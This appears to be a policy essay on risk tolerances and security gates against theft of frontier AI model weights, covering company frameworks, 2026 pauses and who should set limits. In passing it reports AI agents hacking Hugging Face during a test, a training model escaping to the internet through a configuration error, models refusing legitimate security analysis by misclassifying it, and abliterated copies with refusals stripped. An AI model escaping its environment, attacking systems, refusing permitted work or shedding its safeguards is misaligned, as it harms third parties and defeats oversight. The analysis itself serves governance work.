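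HSE does not allow a cost–benefit analysis to be the only argument for an ALARP decision, and this matters most where the result depends on an arbitrary maximum. A regulator could rely instead on the limit for theft probability and on accepted good practice, and use the calculation mainly to compare controls. If two controls cost the same, one that prevents ten times as many thefts as the other is the better choice, whatever the loss from a theft.

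Requirements can also loosen over time. HSE lets a company relax its controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. If an equally capable model became freely available, the exposure period would end and the developer could stop paying for most of the protection.

### A rival with weaker security

A developer might argue that its controls achieve little if thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from a rival. Suppose half of the thefts that a control prevents would happen at the rival instead. The benefit would fall from $77 million to about $39 million a year, and the ratio of cost to benefit for the $300 million control would double to 7.8.

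HSE has two rules that might apply, and they lead to different answers. If a measure transfers risk from the same hazard to other people, as when a fan blows fumes out of a factory and into the street, the company subtracts the added risk from the benefit. But a railway operator does not have to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, which are less safe. HSE leaves that question to the government because the operator can't control passengers' other reasons for choosing to drive.

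The railway rule seems to fit better, because a developer controls neither the thief nor the rival's security. If each developer could cite the other's weak security as a reason to refuse the control, both could refuse it, although the public would benefit if both adopted it. HSE prevents this among the companies it regulates by refusing to treat common industry practice as sufficient.

It can't do the same for a rival in another country. A developer there might avoid the cost, move ahead and have its own weights stolen. A government could decide that this justifies a lower disproportion factor at home, but that is a choice about competition between countries, and the government should state it openly instead of hiding it in an estimate of the control's benefit.

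### Proposals to apply the test to AI

Nobody appears to have published a proposal in 2025 or 2026 to use the gross disproportion test for protecting model weights. HSE's work on AI mainly concerns its use in workplaces. Board minutes from HSE (2026) record that existing law requires companies to identify and manage workplace risks from using AI. HSE also says it is working with other parts of government on its regulatory approach to AI. A state stealing a model and later using it in an attack is very different from the factory accidents and gas leaks HSE normally deals with, so applying the test to weight theft would probably need new legislation.

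Such a law could use the safety case, a document in which the operator of a hazardous site must show that its controls are adequate. A developer of AI models could list every control from an accepted catalogue that it had decided not to adopt, with the cost, the estimated reduction in theft probability, the disproportion factor and the evidence for each figure. An inspector could then challenge a specific figure, such as an estimate that limits on outgoing data would cost $200 million a year.

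## Making training and release depend on the security achieved

A developer that accepts every control the test of gross disproportion requires may still need a year or more to install them. Meanwhile, it has to decide whether to train or use the model it is trying to protect. A security gate is a rule, set in advance, that allows training, internal use or release only once the developer has reached a stated level of security. In the illustrative case, the directors could use their 1% limit on annual theft probability as a gate, and a developer whose probability was still 21.3% would fail it.

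### Five decisions a gate can control

| Decision | Effect on the risk of theft | What a developer that fails the gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Creates something worth stealing | Postpone the run or train a less capable model |
| Keep the finished weights | Prolongs the exposure period | Move every copy to disconnected storage, or delete them all |
| Use the model internally | Puts the weights on more machines and may give more staff access | Limit use to a few people and isolated machines |
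| Sell access over the internet (hosted release) | Connects customers to systems that run the model, and shows thieves what it can do | Keep the model for internal use |
| Publish the weights | Ends the risk of theft by giving everyone a copy | Keep the weights secret |

A gate that applies only to release cannot prevent thefts before then. If the model is worth stealing for six months before its release, the illustrative rate of 0.24 thefts a year implies an 11.3% chance that someone steals it during that time.

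The stolen copy could also be more dangerous than the version customers eventually get. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* explains that researchers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the public version's refusals. An employee could give such a model to a foreign government, or outsiders could exploit a company's weak security to access it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares accidents with internal models to a new aircraft crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

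The gate should therefore cover training. The weights are worthless when a run begins, because they start as random numbers, so the developer should be judged on how good its security will be when the partly trained model becomes worth stealing. If that happens in the fourth month of a six-month run, a developer could start training with its security unfinished and check again before the fourth month. If the security work is late, it can pause the run, save the partly trained model on disconnected drives and resume later. However, managers who have already spent heavily on the run may find a reason to continue it.

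### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights makes the probability of theft irrelevant, but people could still use the model to do harm. In the illustrative case, a theft has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, partly because a stolen copy has a 20% chance of reaching a group that wants to kill on that scale. Publication raises that 20% to nearly 100%, so the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 5%. Even spread over ten years, that risk would be about 0.5% a year, 50 times the directors' limit.

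A developer could therefore meet a limit on theft by publishing the model, which would leave the public in far more danger. A publication gate has to test how much harm the model could do in anyone's hands, and good security can't make up for failing that test.

Refusals trained into the model would offer little protection if its weights were stolen. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that "every open-weight model has an abliterated version of it." An abliterated model is a copy with the refusals removed. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under that term.

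Publishing a model's weights has benefits that theft lacks, because defenders get the model too. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face that month, advanced closed models refused to help the company analyse the attack because they misclassified its work as an attempted exploit, so it used open-weight models instead. Days after the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely.

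The argument about defenders is stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a company can sometimes fix a software flaw in days, and a new vaccine takes much longer. A developer that is unsure can keep a model secret now and publish it later, but it can't withdraw a model it has already published.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the developer can go ahead now, with an annual theft probability of 21.3%, or wait until it has lowered that probability to 1%. Over two years of exposure, the probability of theft is 38.1% if it goes ahead and 2.0% if it waits. At a mean loss of $15.4 billion per theft, the difference of about 36 percentage points adds $5.6 billion to the expected loss. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than $5.6 billion.

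If waiting stopped all research and the lost work were never made up, each month would cost about $830 million, the earlier figure, and $5.6 billion would justify a wait of 6.7 months. Paying for two years of SL4 with extra controls, at $1.3 billion a year, would reduce that to about three and a half months. A developer that counted only its own fifth of the loss would wait at most about six weeks, even if the security were free.

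This comparison assumes that a developer that goes ahead never improves its security. The developer could instead start using the model while it installs the controls. The next table assumes the controls take six months to install.

| Option (illustrative) | Theft probability over two years | Expected loss from theft | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and never improve security | 38.1% | $5.9 billion | 38 in 10,000 |
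| Go ahead and reach 1% a year after six months | 12.6% | $1.9 billion | 13 in 10,000 |
| Wait six months for 1% a year, then go ahead | 2.0% | $0.3 billion | 2 in 10,000 |

Waiting averts only $1.6 billion more in expected loss than the middle option, but it costs $5 billion in lost research over six months. Expected costs alone would therefore favor going ahead and improving security along the way. The directors' limit rules this out because the chance of a catastrophe would be more than six times what they accept for two years.

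A fixed limit has the serious drawback that it would forbid going ahead however much harm the delay caused, even if the model could speed up medical research and save many lives. Its advantage is that the developer can't avoid it by producing a high estimate of that harm, which outsiders would find hard to check. The directors could allow exceptions for very large public benefits, but someone who doesn't profit from the model should then decide whether to grant them.

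### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, describes how OpenAI meets its legal duties. In August, OpenAI added stricter security conditions for a model called Astra.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
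|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate research | Capability tiers for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control; for the August conditions, a possible "Critical" level of cyber ability |
| Attackers covered | Its own standard excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state; its advice to industry extends to teams backed by leading states | No classes of attacker named |
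| Security required | Its existing "ASL-3" protections or better; roughly SL4 recommended for industry at the higher thresholds | Measures such as encryption, approval by several people and logging; stricter controls for Astra; no RAND level |
| Exceptions | A duty to delay applies only in two scenarios that depend on competitors | OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable |
| If safeguards fall short | Delay in those two scenarios; otherwise Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause | No deployment until further safeguards reduce the risk; in August, a pause in some internal work |

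Anthropic's recommendation of SL4 depends on who the likely thieves are. Developers should defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, but the regime's members would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. An agreement between rival states could therefore lower the security required, if each could tell whether the other had stopped stealing.

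Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, ties RAND's security levels to capability thresholds and sets level 2 (SL2) for its first weapons threshold. With the illustrative figures, the annual probability of theft is 12.4% even at SL3, so requiring only SL2 would let the model proceed with a theft probability more than 12 times the directors' limit.

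Most of the 12 companies in the SaferAI study describe major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which leaves them free not to take those steps. They often do not say clearly who makes the final decision or who can veto it. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, so outsiders have nothing definite to check when a company decides whether to train or release a model.

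None of these gates uses a probability of theft. Anthropic wants developers to make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by stealing weights. OpenAI estimates the probability of harm from several kinds of risk and will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, but it does not publish a figure for that level. An outsider can't tell whether a developer with a modelled theft probability of 21.3% a year would pass either test.

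### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy used to set a condition on training and deployment that did not depend on competitors. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safety and security measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this commitment with the present arrangement.

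Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued with weak protection, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also become unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. When it announced the change, it also cited slow government action and argued that it might be unable to reach the higher security levels alone.

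Anthropic still has two conditional duties to delay, both for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The first duty applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under the second duty, if all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, Anthropic must delay until its own measures match theirs.

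Both conditions will be hard to meet. Amodei says leading US companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close. The second condition fails if even one competitor can't demonstrate strong safety measures. Anthropic has no duty to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the most likely situation.

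Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists the change among Anthropic's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when a developer can't show that risks are low. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that they were sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

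Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a delay, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. But a rival that would wait only if Anthropic also waited could rely on a public pledge, whereas now it would have to guess what Anthropic's executives will decide. By weakening its pledge in response to the collective action problem, Anthropic may have made that problem a little harder to solve.

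### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI introduced something close to a security gate that summer. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security controls, including better encryption and protection of the weights.

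OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other tasks could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had restarted the large run on August 28 after putting new requirements in place, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

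Another pause came in September, when OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

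These pauses were mainly about what the models might do on their own. OpenAI wanted to prevent its agents from repeating the attack on Hugging Face that they had carried out during a test. Many of the same controls also protect against theft. For example, disconnecting a computing cluster from the internet makes it harder for a model to escape and for a hacker to steal the weights. But OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much the new controls reduced the probability of theft, so no one outside the company can compare the result with a risk tolerance.

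OpenAI also wrote many of the detailed requirements during the pauses, then decided for itself when it had met them. That may have been unavoidable in an emergency, but a company that sets its requirements while an expensive training run is on hold has a reason to choose ones it can meet quickly.

Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models to improve the protection of its weights and the models' alignment with human values. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that training, originally due to start in November, would begin at least six weeks late. Anthropic had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was moving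 more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

A delay that stopped all research for six weeks would cost the developer in the illustrative case about $1.2 billion. To justify that cost on expected loss alone, the delay would have to lower the probability of theft over the model's life by about 7.5 percentage points. A developer starting from a probability of 38.1% could plausibly achieve this, but one already at 2.0% could not.

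Security measures can impose other burdens besides delay. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Adler questioned whether cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone. He thought research teams would in effect have to move into the data centres. OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks earlier.

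### Rivals who do not wait

The collective action argument has some basis in arithmetic, because one developer's waiting averts less harm when rivals go ahead. Suppose one rival has an equally dangerous model and the same weak security, thefts from the two companies are independent, and only the first theft does new harm. If both go ahead, the probability that someone steals such a model within two years is 61.7%. If one developer waits until its own probability of theft falls to 1% a year, the combined probability is still 39.4%. Waiting therefore lowers the probability by 22 points and averts $3.4 billion in expected harm, compared with 36 points and $5.6 billion if there were no rival. With seven such rivals, waiting lowers the probability by only 1.3 points and averts about $0.2 billion.

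If all eight developers waited, however, the probability would fall from 97.9% to 14.9%, even though each could correctly calculate that its own delay would achieve almost nothing. This supports Anthropic's claim that the industry needs common rules. The calculation is a weaker justification for a single company to go ahead, because every other company can use it too.

Racing is also a poor reason to neglect security if the main competitor is a state that steals models. In the illustrative case, state-level attackers have a 33% chance of taking the model within two years. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to 12 months. If a developer has a nine-month lead and a theft would erase all of it, the developer loses an expected three months of that lead by going ahead with weak security. A shorter delay that nearly eliminated the risk would leave it further ahead on average.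 This calculation somewhat overstates the case for waiting, since a theft late in the exposure period would set the developer back less and the thief would still need enough chips to use the model. The argument also doesn't apply to a domestic rival that doesn't steal.

The pauses in 2026 show that companies in close competition can stop some of their work for weeks. A gate at SL5 might require a delay of a year, and the pauses do not show whether any company would accept one that long.

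### Keeping a gate from moving

Developers are most likely to relax a gate when they reach it, because that is when keeping it requires them to give something up. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic excluded more insiders from the attackers covered by the security standard it was about to apply to a new model. It said the most relevant danger from biological weapons involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It also said that relatively few employees might be capable of theft. Neither reason fully justifies the change, because a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

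The timing of the larger change in February 2026 also invites suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Anthropic may have loosened its policy because its models were nearing the threshold. It may equally have realized, as they got closer, that the old rules were impractical. The public record does not establish which explanation is right.

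Some revisions are reasonable. In July 2026 Anthropic changed its definition of dramatic acceleration in AI research to exclude cases where AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes. That makes the threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic published the change and its reason. SaferAI's researchers point out that without such records, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. A numerical tolerance would also help, because outsiders would notice if a limit rose from 1% to 4%.

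Forecasts can reduce the pressure to change a gate, because they let a developer start security work earlier. Suppose a developer expects to finish a dangerous model in 12 months, and the necessary security takes 15 months to build. If it starts both now, it will wait three months, which costs $2.5 billion on the illustrative figures. If it starts the security work only when the model is ready, it will wait 15 months, which costs $12.5 billion, and its directors will be far more tempted to change the rule. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment that encouraged this kind of preparation. The commitment required it to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached that level. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels.

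It also helps to tighten security before a dangerous ability is confirmed. OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra when it could not rule out Critical abilities, and confirmed those abilities 25 days later. Waiting for confirmation would have left the weights under the old controls for those 25 days.

A developer could also publish its rules for exceptions in advance, including who can grant one and when it expires. If any looser requirement applied only to later models, executives could still correct a bad rule, but loosening it would not help the model currently awaiting approval.

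Outside verification would make all of these rules more credible, but current arrangements give it little force. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether plans go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on comparisons with competitors. Outside review is required only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version, or if the trust asks for it. Anthropic gives reviewers 30 days to comment but need not wait for them before acting. OpenAI's framework provides only that the company "may" seek outside experts' views.

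To verify a security gate, outsiders would need to examine the system before the decision, with enough access to test it. For the illustrative developer, they could check how many people can copy the weights, try to send a large file out of the secure cluster, and review the estimates of attempts and success probabilities. They could not prove that the annual theft probability was below 1%, but they could establish whether the promised controls existed and worked, and whether the developer had changed its assumptions just to pass.

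## Who should set the tolerance

An auditor could confirm that the developer in the illustrative case meets its 1% limit on annual theft probability without learning whether 1% was the right limit. The directors derived that figure from their own decision to limit the yearly probability of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, and almost none of the people such a catastrophe might kill had any say in that decision.

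Nuclear engineers faced this problem early. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) discusses Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr thought that risk analysis involves both scientific questions, such as how likely an accident is, and public policy questions, which depend on people's attitudes and values. Expertise in the scientific questions doesn't give anyone a special right to answer the policy ones. The paper argues that AI safety frameworks still don't adequately address the question "How safe is safe enough?"

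### Developers

A developer knows its system better than anyone else. It can test the model's capabilities, count the employees who can copy the weights and estimate how much a control would slow research. It can also set a limit immediately, while a regulator might need years. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could base these thresholds on risk estimates, model capabilities, safeguards or other factors.

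*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one of the resulting frameworks a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance. That framework only implies that the company would not accept risks that "could cause severe public safety risks".

The main objection to letting developers set the tolerance is that they bear little of the harm. In the illustrative case, the directors' tolerance curve counts losses to everyone and allows an annual theft probability of at most 4.1%. If they applied the same curve only to the company's own losses, which are a fifth of the total, a theft would have to cost $5 billion in total before it counted as a $1 billion loss.

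| Company's own loss above (illustrative) | Total loss needed | Chance if a theft occurs | Tolerance | Highest annual theft probability that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 24.6% | 5% | 20.4% |
| $10 billion | $50 billion | 4.7% | 1% | 21.2% |
| $100 billion | $500 billion | 0.39% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The limit would rise from 4.1% to 20.4% if the directors simply read "losses" as the company's losses, which is what directors normally do. The developer would then almost meet the limit with its original security, at 21.3%. The directors could do this without being dishonest or changing any numbers on their curve.

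RAND also warns that the "idiosyncratic view of one security team" could have consequences far beyond the company, though it accepts that companies should develop their own threat models, since they hold information that they can't responsibly share. For example, a team that has never seen a bribery attempt might not guard against one, and most of the harm would fall on the public. RAND wants policymakers to be able to question companies about how they manage risk, which requires a shared understanding of how much security a given set of measures provides.

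RAND's warning about judgements of fact applies even more strongly to setting the tolerance, because a security team has some expertise on the facts but none on how much risk to accept.

### Regulators

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. They argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, especially when an activity can harm outsiders. They cite Abrahamsen and Aven, who argued in 2012 that authorities, not industry, need to define the criteria for accepting risk. If regulators don't act, Koessler and colleagues would rather have companies set thresholds than have none.

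A regulator can also limit the total risk from all developers, which a developer acting alone can't do because it has no way of knowing what its share should be. If eight developers each allow themselves a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the public faces nearly 8 in 10,000. To hold the total at 1 in 10,000 with equal shares, a regulator would have to cut each developer's limit on annual theft probability from 1% to about 0.125%, and each developer's target for OC5 operations from 2% to 0.25%.

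However, the argument about legitimacy mostly compares regulators with companies. It doesn't show that a regulator has a better claim to set the tolerance than the legislature that gave it its powers. An official who picks a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 without instructions from elected politicians has better incentives than a chief executive, but hardly more public consent.

A regulator may also lack the expertise or independence to set the tolerance. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models, would be an obvious source of technical advice. The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), which deals with competition with China's Communist Party, published a letter from their senior member, Ro Khanna, warning that CAISI had no permanent director. He cited public reporting that the White House had abruptly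 removed two CAISI leaders and that the agency had taken down documents about its testing agreements with companies. An agency in that position would struggle to defend an unpopular limit.

### How nuclear regulators chose their limits

The US and British nuclear limits rest partly on risks that people already lived with, from coal power in the US and from activities such as driving in Britain. The NRC also consulted the public on its safety goals. HSE conceded that choosing an acceptable level of risk systematically is extremely difficult. Its guideline for accidents that kill many people is based on Canvey Island and depends on a judgement by elected ministers.

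These comparisons are harder to make for weight theft. Coal and nuclear stations produce the same electricity, but a frontier model has no obvious alternative whose risks could serve as a standard. Drivers also choose to drive and get something in return, while someone in another country who dies in an attack planned with a stolen model may never have used the model.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification of AI systems, similarly argues that people increasingly use AI where they once relied on human instinct, for instance in emergency response, but that society has no agreed failure rate for these uses and no accident record from which to derive one. Whoever sets the limit therefore has to create a consensus. The paper calls for structured public deliberation, and compares this with the expert process that produced aviation's limit of one in a billion.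 It rules out leaving the choice to engineers or to companies that certify themselves.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) involved a small-scale attempt at this, with a meeting in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop the following month. Participants came from universities, industry, civil society and government. Such discussions can reveal where experts disagree, but they can't provide public consent because the organisers choose the participants. In this case, the participants also did not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

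### Legislatures and the public

The people at risk have the best claim to decide how much risk to accept, usually through a legislature. They can judge whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people is acceptable without knowing who might carry it out. The common objection that voters can't see secret intelligence about attackers is therefore a much weaker argument against letting them set the limit on harm than against letting them choose a security level, since nobody can tell whether SL4 is enough without estimating how often states attack. That choice should not be put to a vote.

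No published survey appears to have asked that question about AI. Surveys mostly ask instead how likely people think a disaster is. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters polled between May 29 and June 3, 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

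This doesn't show that voters have a very high tolerance for the risk. A voter who worries most about rent and medical bills has not agreed to a risk of extinction. Some may believe that politicians can't do anything about it, and others may say "likely" without having a particular probability in mind.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) shows how hard it is to measure small risks. Its survey asked respondents how likely AI was to lead to extinction "in the next decade or two", using a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1% up to 100%. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 had to choose between 0% and 1%, which is 100 times too high. The survey also asked whether companies, national governments or international organisations should manage most of the risks, but that question doesn't cover who should decide how large a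 risk is acceptable.

A better survey could describe the harm and the benefits of going ahead, then ask whether a particular yearly probability of that harm is acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. With that many respondents, researchers could ask half about a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other half about 1 in 100,000. The margin of error would be about 3.1 points for each half and about 4.4 points for the difference between them. If 40% accepted the higher risk and 70% the lower, the answers would give some guidance on where to set a limit. If 55% of each half accepted the risk they were asked about, most people were probably not responding to the number, and a legislature should not treat the result as support for either limit.

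A limit set by experts might not match one set this way. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) finds that the two groups perceive AI differently.

Legislators can also settle questions of fairness that a single probability doesn't capture. Koessler and colleagues point out that limits on risk focus on total harm and can neglect who suffers it, although regulators can design them to account for this. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A legislature could decide that people who get no benefit from a model deserve similar protection, but it can't get consent from people in other countries because they have no vote.

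### Security agencies and insurers

Intelligence agencies know more than anyone else about which states steal secrets and how often. In the illustrative case, perhaps only an agency could say whether OC5 attackers make one attempt every five years or one a year. But few people can check what an agency says, and its interests differ from the public's. It might overstate the threat to gain more influence over AI companies. It might also keep quiet about a software flaw that threatens the weights because it uses the same flaw to spy on others.

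An agency should therefore supply the number of attacks and leave the tolerance to others. Even then, publishing the resulting target can reveal the agency's estimate. If outsiders know that OC4 has 40% of an allowance of 0.01 thefts a year, or 0.004, and that its target is 0.4%, they can divide the first figure by the second and learn that the government expects one OC4 operation a year. A regulator could instead give the exact target to staff with security clearances and publish only a range. A range of 0.1% to 1% would reveal that the government expects between 0.4 and 4 operations a year.

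Insurers have the opposite strengths. They are used to pricing rare events, and they lose money if they get the prices wrong. But an insurer can't cover the whole loss from a catastrophe. If it paid at most $20 billion per theft, and the annual theft probability were 1%, it would expect to pay $42 million a year, while society would expect to lose $154 million, so its premium would leave out nearly three-quarters of the expected harm.

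A premium also doesn't set a limit on risk. An insurer might be willing to cover the developer at 21.3% if the developer paid well over $0.9 billion a year. The insurer's estimates could still be useful evidence for whoever sets the limit.

### International bodies

If ten countries each allowed their developers a combined 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, the yearly chance worldwide would be about 1 in 1,000, and people in countries with no developers would share the risk. An international body could set one global limit and divide it among countries. International bodies have set risk thresholds before, and Koessler and colleagues list examples from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization.

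Members would struggle to agree on a limit for weight theft because some of them would be trying to steal from others. No government is likely to tell a committee that includes its rivals how many of their operations it has detected. A state that doubts it can build the best models might also prefer a loose limit, because weak security elsewhere would help it catch up. Members could more easily agree on a limit for harm, since even a state that steals models does not want a terrorist group to get one. Each country could then turn that limit into its own security requirements.

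Governments have made little progress even on that. At Seoul, they said they intended to identify thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without mitigation. *Bounding the Black Box* found in April 2026 that no major jurisdiction had yet taken deliberate action to decide acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI.

### Who decides now

Developers still mostly set the tolerance, because the laws that apply to them use terms that someone else has to interpret. According to Koessler and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It also calls for risk management to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. A developer with an annual theft probability of 1% and one with 21.3% could both claim to comply. The EU's code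 of practice doesn't settle the matter, since it allows risk estimates in words and doesn't specify the size of the safety margin.

California's SB-53 makes a large developer's own framework enforceable but lets the developer choose what to promise in it. A 2023 federal executive order required companies to report who possessed the weights of their largest models and how they protected those weights, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

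In September 2026, Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards for AI. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Those arrangements could help enforce a limit on risk, but they don't set one. An auditor can't report that a company has exceeded its tolerance unless the company has stated what that tolerance is.

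### Letters about weight theft

Members of Congress have begun to ask companies for some of the facts needed to set a limit. In April 2026, US senators wrote to AI companies about protecting their technology from China. Questions published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) include whether each company believes it can robustly secure its weights against Chinese attackers, how many people have privileged access to them and how that number has changed. The senators also asked Amazon how it vets and monitors staff with such access, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They asked what government help would be useful. Leading AI companies have also taken part in classified briefings for Congress.

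Khanna went further on weight theft. The day after Trump's announcement, he wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illicit access to their weights, and details of their defences. He argued that a theft by a hostile group could endanger all humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the US lead in AI. He told Reuters that the public can't trust Silicon Valley billionaires to write the rules that keep it safe. None of the companies had responded when the story appeared.

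A witness at a hearing of Khanna's committee supported his concern about China. According to the committee's Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, said, "We are not in a position to safeguard our model weights" if the Chinese Communist Party decides to steal them. This is his opinion about what would happen if China tried, not an estimate of how often it tries.

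The data Khanna wants would help with that. Suppose each of eight developers detects one OC4 operation in a year. From its own record, each developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the underlying rate is between about 0.03 and 5.6 a year. If the government combined all eight records, and the developers were equally attractive targets, the range would narrow to between 0.4 and 2.0 a year for each developer. Both ranges would leave out undetected operations.

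A company could answer all of these questions without revealing how much risk it accepts, so Khanna could also ask what annual probability of theft it estimates and above what probability it would stop training or using the model. Even a refusal to answer the second question would be informative.

### Dividing the work

No candidate has both all the necessary knowledge and a good claim to decide, which suggests splitting the job. In the simplest version, the government sets the limit on harm and supplies an estimate of the number of attacks, the developer works out which controls it needs, and an independent auditor checks the result.

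In the illustrative case, the government would set the limit of 1 in 10,000, and its agencies would estimate four, one and 0.2 attempts a year for OC3, OC4 and OC5. To calculate a target, the developer also needs the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, which the case assumes is 1%. The simple version makes nobody responsible for estimating that chance.

A developer that estimates the chance of a group's attack succeeding because of the model largely controls its own security requirement. If it put that chance at 1% instead of 5%, its limit on annual theft probability would rise from 1% to 5%, even though the government's tolerance stayed at 1 in 10,000.

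Different people should estimate the chance that a dangerous group gets a copy of the model and the chance that it then succeeds in an attack. Intelligence agencies know most about who might obtain a copy, while the developer and outside testers know most about what the model would add to an attacker's abilities. A regulator should combine the two estimates, because its staff gain nothing from a low answer. The division of tasks below includes two that were missing: combining the estimates and estimating how well the controls work.

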